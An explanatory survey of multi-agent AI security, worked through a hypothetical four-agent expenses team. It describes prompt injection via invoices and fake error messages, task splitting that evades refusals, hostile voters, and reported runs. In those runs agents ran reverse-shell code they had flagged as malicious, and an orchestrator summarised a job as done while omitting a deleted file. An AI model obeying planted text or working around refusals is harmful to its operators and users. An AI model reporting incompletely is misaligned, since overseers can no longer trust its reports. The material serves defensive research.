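# Robustness as a Security Property of Multi-Agent AI Systems

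## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to be robust?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that share work by exchanging messages, memory and authority. Companies use AI agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and agents from different companies are starting to interact. Robustness, as a security property, is a group's ability to produce sound results and act only as its owners permit while an attacker tries to make it do otherwise. The attacker may plant text in a document that one agent will read, or control one of the agents outright.

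### Agents, tools and teams

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the word "agent" only for a model that runs inside a loop, in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. Ordinary software around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. The harness can also stop at set points and wait for a person's approval. A tool is anything the loop lets the model operate, such as a search engine, a database, an email account or a payment service. Tools make mistakes more harmful because an agent with a payment tool that gets a bank account wrong sends money to that account, instead of only writing a wrong sentence as a chatbot would.

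Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the output of one can affect another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, lists four channels for that influence: messages, shared state, joint decisions and delegated actions. Its definition depends on interaction between agents, regardless of how many models they use. Four agents running on the same model can therefore form a multi-agent system, but a single agent that queries its model ten times and keeps the most common answer does not.

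Many groups have an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Many also have a shared memory, a store that several agents read and write. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2025) traces this idea to the "blackboard" of early speech-understanding software, where separate programs posted partial results for others to refine or refute. Topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next; in a star, all messages go through one central agent; in a fully connected group, any agent can write to any other. The topology affects how far a false statement can spread and which agents it must pass through.

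### An expenses team

Suppose a company hands its expense claims and supplier invoices to four agents.

- The mail reader opens incoming messages and attachments, extracts the claimant, the amount, the purpose and the bank account, and writes them into a claims record.
- The planner is the orchestrator. It decides what each claim needs and assigns the work.
- The policy checker compares a claim with the company's spending rules and answers "approve" or "refuse".
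- The payment agent holds the credentials for the company's bank account and pays the claims that the planner passes on as approved.

The claims record is the team's shared memory, which all four agents can read and write. Messages run through the planner, so the topology is a star. The agents have different levels of authority, presumably on purpose. The mail reader handles text from strangers all day and cannot move money, which is the job of a payment agent that never opens email.

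Real deployments are close to this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker who takes over one low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow can modify contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every step.

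The expenses team can fail even when no agent makes a mistake. Say a forged claim names a thief's bank account. The mail reader copies the account number accurately. The policy checker confirms that the amount and purpose fit the rules, which do not mention account numbers. The payment agent pays the claim because it was approved. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls security in these systems non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can add up to an unsafe system. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) advises Australian organisations to evaluate interacting agents together. Robustness is therefore a property of the whole team, and good test results for each agent do not establish it.

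### Integrity among the aims of security

Computer security has three classical aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. An attacker who reads employees' bank details in the claims record breaches it. Integrity means that only authorized parties alter or steer results, stored state or actions. An attacker who redirects a payment breaches it. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. An attacker who floods the mail reader until claims processing stops breaches it.

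Robustness here concerns integrity. Confidentiality and availability matter when an integrity failure compromises them, which happens easily. If planted text steers the mail reader into forwarding the claims record to an outside address, the loss of integrity leads to a loss of confidentiality. Another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate involves all three aims. Overloaded agents pick a malicious tool, the tool feeds instructions back into the system and compromises a second agent, and false information spreads while sensitive data becomes reachable.

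Nakamura and colleagues attacked the confidentiality, availability and integrity of a simulated team of ten agents that schedule meetings, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. An agent told to keep personal information private disclosed it accurately when another agent asked. Overfilling the agents' context, the limited text a model can take in at once, crashed all 30 runs. The integrity attacks had little effect. One hostile agent moved the team's normalised score from 81.8 to 81.7, and three rounds of poisoned messages brought it to 79.1. The spread between runs was five to ten points.

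The score measures the average quality of a schedule, so this result is not good evidence of integrity. An expenses team that pays 999 claims correctly and one to a thief would also score well on average. Counting integrity failures requires a stated rule about what must not happen.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of software that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV instructing the model to approve the application, and the model does so. In the expenses team, an invoice attachment might contain a line instructing any software that reads it to record a new bank account for a regular supplier. If the mail reader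 complies, an outsider has changed the company's records without having access to them.

That title makes a comparison with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the query and the form's contents separately, so that the database engine never interprets the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the operator's instructions and the invoice as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the untrusted part or train the model to give it less weight, which lowers the odds of a successful attack. David C thinks it very possible that no method will ever remove the problem entirely.

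Better models alone would not remove a further difficulty, which is that the same instruction can be legitimate or an attack. When an employee emails "please use my new account from March", the company wants the team to follow the instruction, but the same sentence from an impostor is an attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines attacks by who issued the text and what task it serves. It calls prompt injection indirect when an agent follows instructions from a source without authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Prompt injection is direct when an authorised user's prompt conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as those the operator has set. An example is an employee telling the team to forget about receipts. A filter that blocked every instruction in every email would stop some attacks, but it would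 also stop the team from processing claims.

### The confused deputy

A hijacked mail reader would do limited harm if nothing it wrote could lead to a payment. The way it reaches the money is an example of a problem much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a common compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, which the user presumably could not have done directly.

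No component had malfunctioned. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and the compiler's code had been correct until the staff added that permission. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the system that housed it, with no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. A confused deputy is a component, like this compiler, that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority.

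The payment agent is a deputy too. The company gives it the power to pay, but the request to pay a given claim can be traced back through the planner and the mail reader to whoever wrote the email. The bank sees a valid credential and the payment agent sees an approved claim, with no sign that the request began with a stranger. Keeping the payment agent away from the inbox helps less than it seems to. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that agents treat each other's output as trusted language, so a planted line that survives one agent's summary can reach the next agent as an instruction. David C adds that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, while a language model is "inherently confusable", so the advice is to limit what a fooled model can do.

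### Where an attacker can stand

Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions.

| Position | What the attacker controls | In the expenses team |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Material or services that the group consults | A supplier's invoice with planted text |
| The user's seat | An authorised user's access | An employee who tries to talk the team out of the receipt rule |
| A member of the group | One or more of the agents | A policy checker from an outside vendor that approves the attacker's claims |
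| Shared infrastructure | The coordinator, message routing, stored state or monitoring | The claims record, where the attacker changes account numbers after approval |

An attacker who controls the planner belongs in the last row because the planner coordinates the other agents. Attackers in the same position can differ widely in power. One outsider may get a single invoice into the inbox, while another runs a currency-rate website that the team consults every day. Yang and colleagues therefore want a threat model, which states what an attacker can do, to cover capabilities and persistence as well as position, and to name the party and the property being protected.

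An attack can also start outside the team and move inside it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* uses the idea of a hostile agent in the team for two cases: an attacker has compromised a member from its creation, or somebody poisons an internal message during a run. When an invoice takes over the mail reader, an attack that began in outside content continues from something close to a hostile member. A single email that several agents read could compromise more than one of them, which would break the assumption behind any guarantee of the form "safe with at most one hostile member".

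### A working definition

Standards bodies also use "robustness" for steady performance when conditions change, for example when invoices arrive in a new layout or a poor scan. That is worth having, but it is a different quantity. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two separate measures, one for resistance to attack and one for stability under small changes of input. For the security meaning, a definition in the style of cryptography works well. A system is robust for a protected property P, an attacker class A and a tolerance d if, for every attacker a in A,

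Pr[the system violates P while a attacks] ≤ d.

The probability is taken over the randomness in the models' outputs and the mix of ordinary work the system receives. An attacker may choose to do nothing, so d can never be lower than the rate at which the system violates P by accident. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* gives a similar result for classifiers, in which the bound on vulnerability includes a term for failures on clean inputs. The proof covers only a restricted kind of attack, and extending it to models that generate text is an open problem.

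A designer has to write down a property that an observer could check. "No payment goes to an account outside the register of employees and suppliers" works, because a few lines of ordinary code can test it on every payment. "The team handles claims sensibly" is too vague to test. The company really wants something closer to "no payment happens because a stranger asked for it", which is far harder to check. Siu and colleagues work out that such a check would need to know which inputs led to the action, where those inputs came from, and what objective the action served. They model this knowledge as "oracle functions", idealised sources of answers, because nobody can simply read it off a neural network. The easier property still leaves a gap. If injected text gets a false account into the register, a payment to that account satisfies the rule, so the designer needs a further property about who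 may change the register.

**The attacker class.** The definition covers "every attacker", and a list of known attacks is a poor substitute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, handled instructions planted in simulated office work. According to CAISI's *Technical Blog*, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for that model, and the best succeeded in 81%. The model is long out of date, but the gap shows that a low success rate for old attacks may be weak evidence that an agent can resist new ones.

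The class can also be too wide to be useful. No design of the expenses team withstands an attacker who controls both the payment software and the bank credentials. A designer has to say which positions and powers the design covers and state that it doesn't cover the rest. If the claim is about a share of hostile members, the designer must also say who counts as a member. Yang and colleagues note that the share of malicious agents may change during a run in systems where agents can join or create other agents.

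A figure for the tolerance d means little unless we know whether it applies to one attempt or a whole campaign. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results in which an attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with probability 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For the best model from any other developer, the probability within 15 attempts was 16.5%. If attempts were independent, a success rate of p per attempt would give 1 − (1 − p)^k over k attempts, or about 3% when p is 0.2% and k is 15. The measured 2.0% is lower, probably because attackers fail every time on some test cases and succeed early on others. CAISI found the same pattern on a larger scale. Making 25 attempts raised the average success rate over five harmful tasks from 57% to 80%, where independence would have predicted nearly 100%.

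Invoices cost almost nothing to send. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker who sent 500 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure may well be lower, but the company should care about the chance of any success across all attempts, so d should be stated for a given number of attempts and period of time. The test results above also describe a single agent or model reading hostile text. A team could do better if a later agent catches the error, or worse if several agents read the same invoice.

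Different properties need different tolerances. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and an average over them hides the cases that matter most. A company might accept that one hostile message in a thousand gets a claim into the wrong category, but not accept that rate for payments. A tolerance of zero is realistic only where ordinary code enforces the property. If the payment software blocks payments to every account outside the register, the wording of an email can't change that, and the attacker would have to get the register changed.

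## Why is this a matter of security and not only of reliability?

Reliability means working correctly despite ordinary errors that nobody chose. Engineers have good methods for improving it, such as testing each part, measuring how often it fails, and adding spare parts so that one failure does not matter. These methods work poorly for making a group of agents robust to attack. Spare parts help when failures are independent, but an attacker can make failures happen together. Testing each agent does not protect a group that can fail in ways its individual agents do not.

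### An attacker chooses the errors

Suppose the company with the expenses team replaces its policy checker with five checkers, which vote on whether a claim follows the rules. Each checker is wrong on 10% of claims, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when at least three checkers are wrong about the same claim, which has probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

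or about 0.9%. Voting has cut the error rate by a factor of nearly twelve. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785: if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

Suppose some of the checkers are broken or hostile. A broken checker votes at random, while an attacker who knows the right answer makes a hostile checker vote against it.

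| Bad checkers out of five | Majority wrong if they guess | Majority wrong if they are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 27% |
| 3 | 20% | 100% |

If one of the five checkers is hostile, the majority vote fails whenever at least two of the four honest checkers err. If two are hostile, an error by one honest checker is enough. If three are hostile, the attacker decides every vote, no matter how good the other two are.

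Accuracy records may not expose the hostile checker. If it votes last and can see the other votes, it only needs to vote wrongly when the honest checkers are split two against two, which happens on 4.9% of claims. It then causes all the damage shown in the table while making half as many mistakes as an honest checker, so a company that dropped its least accurate checker each month would keep it.

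An attacker can also get a false claim approved without tampering with any checker, by choosing one that checkers tend to get wrong. The 10% error rate is an average over ordinary claims, and the rate for a particular claim can be much higher. If some wording fools each of the five checkers 80% of the time, independently, the majority approves the claim 94% of the time. Five checkers are worse than one on this claim because majority voting favors whichever answer each checker is more likely to give.

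*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* gives two results about majority votes. The first is that accuracy rises with the size of the committee if the models' errors are independent. The second is that the vote is right on every permitted variation of an input if more than half of the models answer correctly on all of them. Only the second result still holds when an attacker picks the variation. Its assumption is much harder to establish, since someone has to show that the same majority answers correctly on every variation. Voting rules designed for hostile members also limit how many of them a group can tolerate.

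### Models share their mistakes

The independence of checkers is doubtful even when nobody is attacking the system. If five checkers read the same claims record, they will all rely on a false entry in it. If they are copies of one model, they will tend to misread the same sentence. Using models from different companies helps, but less than one might hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for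 shared companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, which would cause good models to be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Still, the results give little reason to expect that better models will make more independent mistakes.

A standard formula converts correlation into a number of effective votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, here about 2.6, and no number of similar models would amount to three. *Agreement Overstates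 Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any panel whose errors stay equally and positively correlated.

Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The sample deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of those errors are debatable. Results are similar on tasks with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classifying software packages were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations.

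Suppose that all the honest checkers among the five share one judgement, right or wrong, on 39% of claims and judge independently on the rest. Each is still wrong 10% of the time, but their errors have a correlation of 0.39. With no attacker, the majority is wrong on 4.4% of claims, nearly as often as when one checker is hostile and the others judge independently. Adding a hostile checker raises the figure to 7.1%. With two hostile checkers it is 20%, which is lower than the table's 27% for independent checkers because the honest checkers' mistakes are concentrated on fewer claims.

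Correlation does not always raise the average error rate, but a forger can look for the cases where the models fail together. On each of Kohli's 51 items, the vote of nine models was wrong even though none of them was hostile, and on 29 of those items all nine gave the same wrong answer. None of these studies included an attacker, so they show that shared blind spots exist but not how hard they are to find. A company that treats five approvals as five separate pieces of evidence is assuming that nobody will search for those blind spots.

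### Splitting a task can get it past a refusal

Most teams of agents divide up work instead of voting on it, so a team could fail even if each agent works when tested alone.

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested twelve teams of agents and one single agent against a malicious user who typed in harmful requests. The requests came from three existing test sets: BrowserART for agents that operate a web browser, RedCode-Gen for those that write code, and OS-Harm for those that operate a desktop computer. The researchers kept the requests fixed and varied the agents' roles, topology and memory. Their main model was GPT-4o, from 2024. Some of its results in the browser, on 100 harmful tasks and 42 ordinary ones, are shown below.

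| Design | Refused at the planning stage | Harmful task completed | Ordinary task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 10% | 93% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, given a goal | 94% | 5% | 83% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, given one step at a time | 82% | 3% | 93% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 40% | 38% | 95% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 45% | 31% | 98% |
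| Chain of four specialists | 53% | 16% | 95% |
| Fully connected group of four | 78% | 7% | 81% |

The team with two specialists completed almost four times as many harmful tasks as the single agent but did about equally well on ordinary ones, so a buyer could not have detected the risk from its ordinary performance. The designs that completed 3% to 5% of the harmful tasks may or may not be safer than the single agent. With 100 tasks, a gap of five could be chance, and the researchers disagreed with the automated scoring in 7% of the logs they checked. The 28-task gap between the two-specialist team and the single agent is too large to be explained by chance or scoring errors.

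Hagag and colleagues think that splitting a task hides its purpose. Suppose a dishonest manager asks the expenses team to pay a supplier that does not exist and to make the paperwork look routine. An agent that reads the whole request has good reason to refuse. But if the planner asks one agent to add a supplier, another to record an invoice and a third to pay it, each agent receives a request like the ones it handles every day. The browser specialists had even less evidence of the purpose, since each could perform only a few kinds of action, such as clicking or filling in a field. Among the designs with specialists, the fully connected group, in which every agent could see the goal, refused most often.

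This explanation also fits the code results, at least partly. A single agent completed 9% of the harmful coding tasks, while a chain of designer, coder, reviewer and tester completed 43%. Refusals at the planning stage fell from 84% to 8%. The researchers suggest that because the chain resembles a normal engineering process, a harmful request looks like a specification by the time it reaches the later agents.

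Hidden purpose is only part of the explanation, because the orchestrator reads the full request and planning refusals still fell from 75% to 40% when it had two specialists to direct. Hagag and colleagues describe a gap in responsibility, in which the orchestrator divides the task without judging it and the specialists cannot judge what they do not see. Harmful completion went from 31% to 33% when the researchers gave the browser team of four specialists a full history of everyone's actions and reasoning, even though shared memory ought to narrow that gap. No topology was safest for both browser and code tasks. The star was the riskiest in the browser and the least risky of the three for code.

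Newer models did much better. GPT-5.4, the newest in the study, completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks and about 1% of harmful coding tasks in any design. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 7% in the browser. Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% as a single agent to 40% with two specialists, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rose from 27% to 42%. Safety training apparently determines much of the effect, and strong training nearly removed it on these tasks. But nobody tailored the requests to GPT-5.4 or the team it worked in. An attacker who studied how the planner divides its work might succeed more often than a fixed list of requests did.

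The desktop results are weak evidence in either direction. GPT-4o completed at most 2% of the ordinary desktop tasks, so when it failed to complete a harmful one, it may have been unable to. GPT-5.4 completed 22% to 50% of the ordinary tasks, depending on how the roles were divided. It completed 11% of the harmful tasks as a single agent and 16% with one executor, a difference of only two tasks out of 44. With four specialists the rate fell to 7%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 42% to 22%, so that team may have been less capable rather than safer.

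The study covers one of the four starting positions for an attacker, the user's seat. It did not test planted text or hostile members.

### Can secure parts make a secure whole?

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues regard the non-compositional security of multi-agent systems as "structurally different from anything preceding it". They argue that this is because agents hold different information, networks amplify small disturbances, groups can behave as if they had aims that no member has, and attackers can corrupt the shared state that agents use to coordinate. They support this view with a taxonomy of threats and case studies, but no theorem. One case study is a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with a weaker Llama model whose safeguards had been removed. The user sent the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task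 to Claude and the openly harmful parts to Llama. Together the models produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, against less than 3% for either alone.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. A forbidden outcome may require two capabilities at the same time. If one agent has only the first and another has only the second, neither can reach the outcome alone, so each passes a safety check. Together they can reach it. In the expenses team, the first capability could be the power to add an account to the register and the second the power to pay any registered account. An agent with only one of these powers cannot pay a stranger, but two agents that act on each other's output can. Spera found such joint requirements in 43% of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools. The figure counts ordinary dependencies,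 most of which presumably lead to nothing harmful.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about groups and argues that even a single agent's safety can't always be verified. It constructs an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe requires knowing whether the first program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. The result applies to agents that can run any program, so it doesn't stop a company from checking a payment agent whose only tool is a fixed transfer function, which is a reason to prefer such tools.

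Spera acknowledges that security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine privileges. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), which covers permission checks on agents' individual actions, cites a 1988 paper in which McCullough showed that two systems can each protect their secrets in isolation but leak them once connected. McCullough also proposed a stricter property that still holds when systems are connected. In later work, researchers have likewise found that a property fails to compose, then identified conditions under which a stronger one does.

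The best-known example is universal composability, which Ran Canetti introduced for cryptographic protocols in 2001. The definition compares a protocol with an imaginary trusted party that does the same job perfectly. The protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, some attack on the trusted party has the same effect, so that no surrounding program, including any other protocol that might be running, can tell the two cases apart. Engineers can therefore put a protocol with such a proof into a larger system and reason as though the trusted party were there. Many tasks can meet this definition only with some prior setup, such as public keys that everyone already trusts.

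Two features of that definition are hard to reproduce with language models. It needs an exact description of the perfect version of the job, and nobody has one for "decide whether this claim is reasonable". It also covers every possible surrounding program, while a test of a model covers only the inputs in the test. If an agent refused harmful requests when tested alone, that doesn't show how it will behave when an orchestrator sends it fragments of requests.

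The software around the models is easier to reason about. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a small programming language for agents and proves that every program written in it, including agents that generate and run code, satisfies noninterference. In its integrity version, noninterference means that changing untrusted inputs does not change the results that should not depend on them. The proof, which has been checked with the proof assistant Lean, is a clear exception to any blanket claim that agent security does not compose. But to apply this approach to the expenses team, which exists to let outside emails influence payments, a designer would have to specify exactly which influences to allow.

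*CONTINUITY* (2026) states that when a system combines several separate controls, the guarantees each control gives about its output must cover the assumptions the next one makes about its input. When the expenses team paid the forged claim, the mail reader guaranteed only that the account number matched the email. The payment agent assumed that the account belonged to the claimant, and nobody had checked that assumption against the mail reader's guarantee.

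The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make. Good results for separate agents do not establish security for the group unless someone has stated what each agent assumes and guarantees, and shown that these are compatible. People have usually done neither for agents that exchange free text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also allow that a group might be more robust than a single agent if its members can check one another.

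### Is it only single-agent weakness, repeated?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say the underlying fault is in the models. On this view, an agent that never obeyed planted text and always recognised a harmful request would be safe in any team, so effort should go into training better models. GPT-5.4's results partly support this objection.

Whether it is right depends on the failure. Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which interaction can contribute to one.

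- An inherited effect stays about the same without the interaction. Planted text makes the mail reader record the wrong amount, as it would if the mail reader worked alone.
- An interaction-amplified effect is possible without the interaction, which makes it more likely, more persistent or more harmful. Planted text changes an account number in the claims record, and the payment agent sends money there.
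- A composition-induced effect appears only in combination. One agent can edit the register, another can pay registered accounts, and between them they can pay a stranger.
- A structurally multi-agent effect concerns a property that exists only in a group. An attacker who controls three of the five checkers has captured a majority, and a single agent has no majority to capture.

For the first three, a researcher can remove the interaction and see whether the failure stays, shrinks or disappears. That does not work for a captured majority, because removing the group also removes the thing being protected. In that case, the researcher has to keep the group and vary something inside it, such as the number of hostile members. Many published evaluations lack a comparison suited to the effect they report.

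By this test, the shared blind spots that Kohli measured are largely inherited, because they belong to the models and voting doesn't remove them. The browser results of Hagag and colleagues are mostly amplification, since the single agent also completed 10% of the harmful tasks. The sceptic is right that better models would help with both. Working in a team can also reduce harmful completion. GPT-4o's rate was lowest in the team whose executor received one step at a time.

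Better models help much less with the other two kinds. Two agents with complementary powers can pay a stranger even if each decides sensibly on the information it has, and the remedy is to assign the powers differently. When an attacker controls three of the five checkers, it no longer matters how good a model the company chose for them, because the attacker decides how they vote.

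## How does hostile content pass through honest agents?

An attacker can steer a team of agents without controlling any of them, by planting text that one of them will read. The attack can work simply by getting that text into the agent's report, even if the agent does nothing harmful itself, because other agents act on its reports.

### How a report becomes an instruction

An attack on the expenses team could go like this.

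1. A stranger emails an attachment that looks like an invoice. It contains only an imitation error message, with the false claim that the invoice will open once the supplier's new bank account is in the register.
2. The mail reader tells the planner that it could not open the invoice and passes on the supposed remedy.
3. The planner is trying to finish the claim and has found a technical obstacle with a known fix. It tells the agent that maintains the register to add the account.
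4. That agent gets an ordinary instruction from the planner and follows it.

The mail reader accurately reported what it found, but by step 4 nothing in the instruction shows that a stranger wrote the request. Yang and colleagues point out that every exchange in such a chain can be valid on its own, even as summaries and delegation omit the request's origin and purpose, which a later agent would need to judge it.

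*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls this control-flow hijacking. A team's control flow is which agents act, in what order, and with what instructions. The paper distinguishes data, the content a task is about (such as the amount on an invoice), from metadata, the status reports, error messages and progress updates that agents use to coordinate (such as "the attachment would not open"). A false status report can be more harmful than a false amount, which spoils only one claim, because the report can bring in an agent with powers the task never needed.

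An orchestrator can't simply ignore error reports, since much of its usefulness comes from trying another approach after a failure. But a language model receives both error messages and file contents as text, so a file can contain a fake error message that the model may mistake for a real one. Ordinary programs avoid this problem because the operating system sends them error codes separately from a file's contents.

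### Tests on three frameworks

Triedman and colleagues attacked agent teams built with three open-source kits, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, and changed the default settings as little as possible. In the main test, the user asked the team to look at a web page. The page led the agents to download a file containing a hostile program, usually with a false error message that made running the file look like the only way to read it. The program would have opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's computer. The researchers altered the agent that runs code so that it recorded a marker instead of opening the shell.

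The experiment used three false error messages and two wordings of the user's request. Each combination ran ten times, giving 60 runs for each pairing of a design and a model. The models date from 2024.

| Design | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Reported average | Older injection templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
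| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% | – |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% | 1% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% | 0% |

The reported averages range from 45% to 64%, compared with 0% to 1% for three injection templates from earlier research. Some of these averages are lower than the mean of the individual models' figures, which is 77% for the fixed order, so the individual figures are a better guide.

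When a user asked outright for a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran one. But teams running on GPT-4o ran the hostile program in 58% to 90% of the main trials, where running it looked like a step towards reading a file. The attack also worked when agents took turns in a fixed order, so it does not depend on an orchestrator that chooses who acts next. Each agent could see part of what the others had done, which was apparently enough for the attack to work.

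Other ways of delivering the attack had mixed success. A screenshot of the page, with no text for software to extract, worked in 27% to 36% of AutoGen runs. A malicious file already on the computer worked in 58% to 77% of runs with AutoGen and CrewAI but only 3% with MetaGPT.

The researchers designed the false errors to exploit how the teams coordinate, but nobody had written the older templates for these frameworks, so the contrast between the two is less striking than it looks. Siu and colleagues' definition of indirect prompt injection also includes control-flow hijacking. The near-zero figures show that these teams resisted some familiar wordings, but as in CAISI's tests, that is weak evidence that they would resist new ones.

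### When an agent notices the danger

In some runs, an agent recognised the threat and the team went ahead anyway. One CrewAI orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It made a harmless dummy file, practised on that, realised it was not what the user wanted, and then ran the hostile file. In several other CrewAI runs, the coding agent saw that the program was malicious and wrote warnings into the code. It then reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

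In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote a reverse shell itself and added a comment saying that the code was dangerous and nobody should execute it. The code-execution agent then ran it.

When an agent refuses a task, its refusal also serves as a status report to the orchestrator, which may try to work around it as it would any other obstacle. Safety training enabled these agents to object, but their objections did not stop the run.

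Having a second agent check the work may not help either if it reads the same material. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for Python programming advice from a local page that contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The first agent deleted the file and returned the advice. A second agent, assigned to verify the work, fetched the page again and confirmed its title, headings and nine topics, but also carried out the deletion instruction. The orchestrator, running on MiniMax-M3, accepted both reports and gave the user a confident summary that didn't mention the missing file. This is a single case, but it shows that agents can verify the data correctly without preventing damage elsewhere.

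### Does the team make it worse?

The 2025 study did not compare its team with one agent that had the same tools, so its results cannot show how much the team contributed. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. Its team of agents answers questions about a company's employees and consists of an orchestrator, an agent that queries a database, and an agent that sends email. The database has a public table and a private one with social security numbers. The database agent can open the private table only when the user has the right to see it.

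The attacker lacks that right, so they put text into the public table. When a privileged employee asks something harmless, such as which department a colleague works in, the database agent reads the planted text and fetches the private numbers. It reports to the orchestrator that someone must send them to a certain address. The orchestrator passes this to the email agent, which sends them. The access control works as designed, because the request comes from a session with the required privileges.

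In this version, an attack on GPT-4.1 succeeded about once in every 17 to 56 queries, depending on the database and how much the attacker knew about it. GPT-4.1 mini leaked once in every 4 to 9 queries. Claude Sonnet 4 did not leak in 3,000 runs.

To compare the team with a single agent, the researchers changed the attacker's goal to copying private data into the public table, which the database agent can do alone. GPT-4.1 did this about once in 170 to 250 queries when it worked alone, and once in 42 to 63 when it worked under an orchestrator. Claude Sonnet 4 never did it alone but occasionally did under an orchestrator, at most once in 78 queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat safer in the team. An orchestrator can therefore make an attack succeed more often, but the effect depends on the model.

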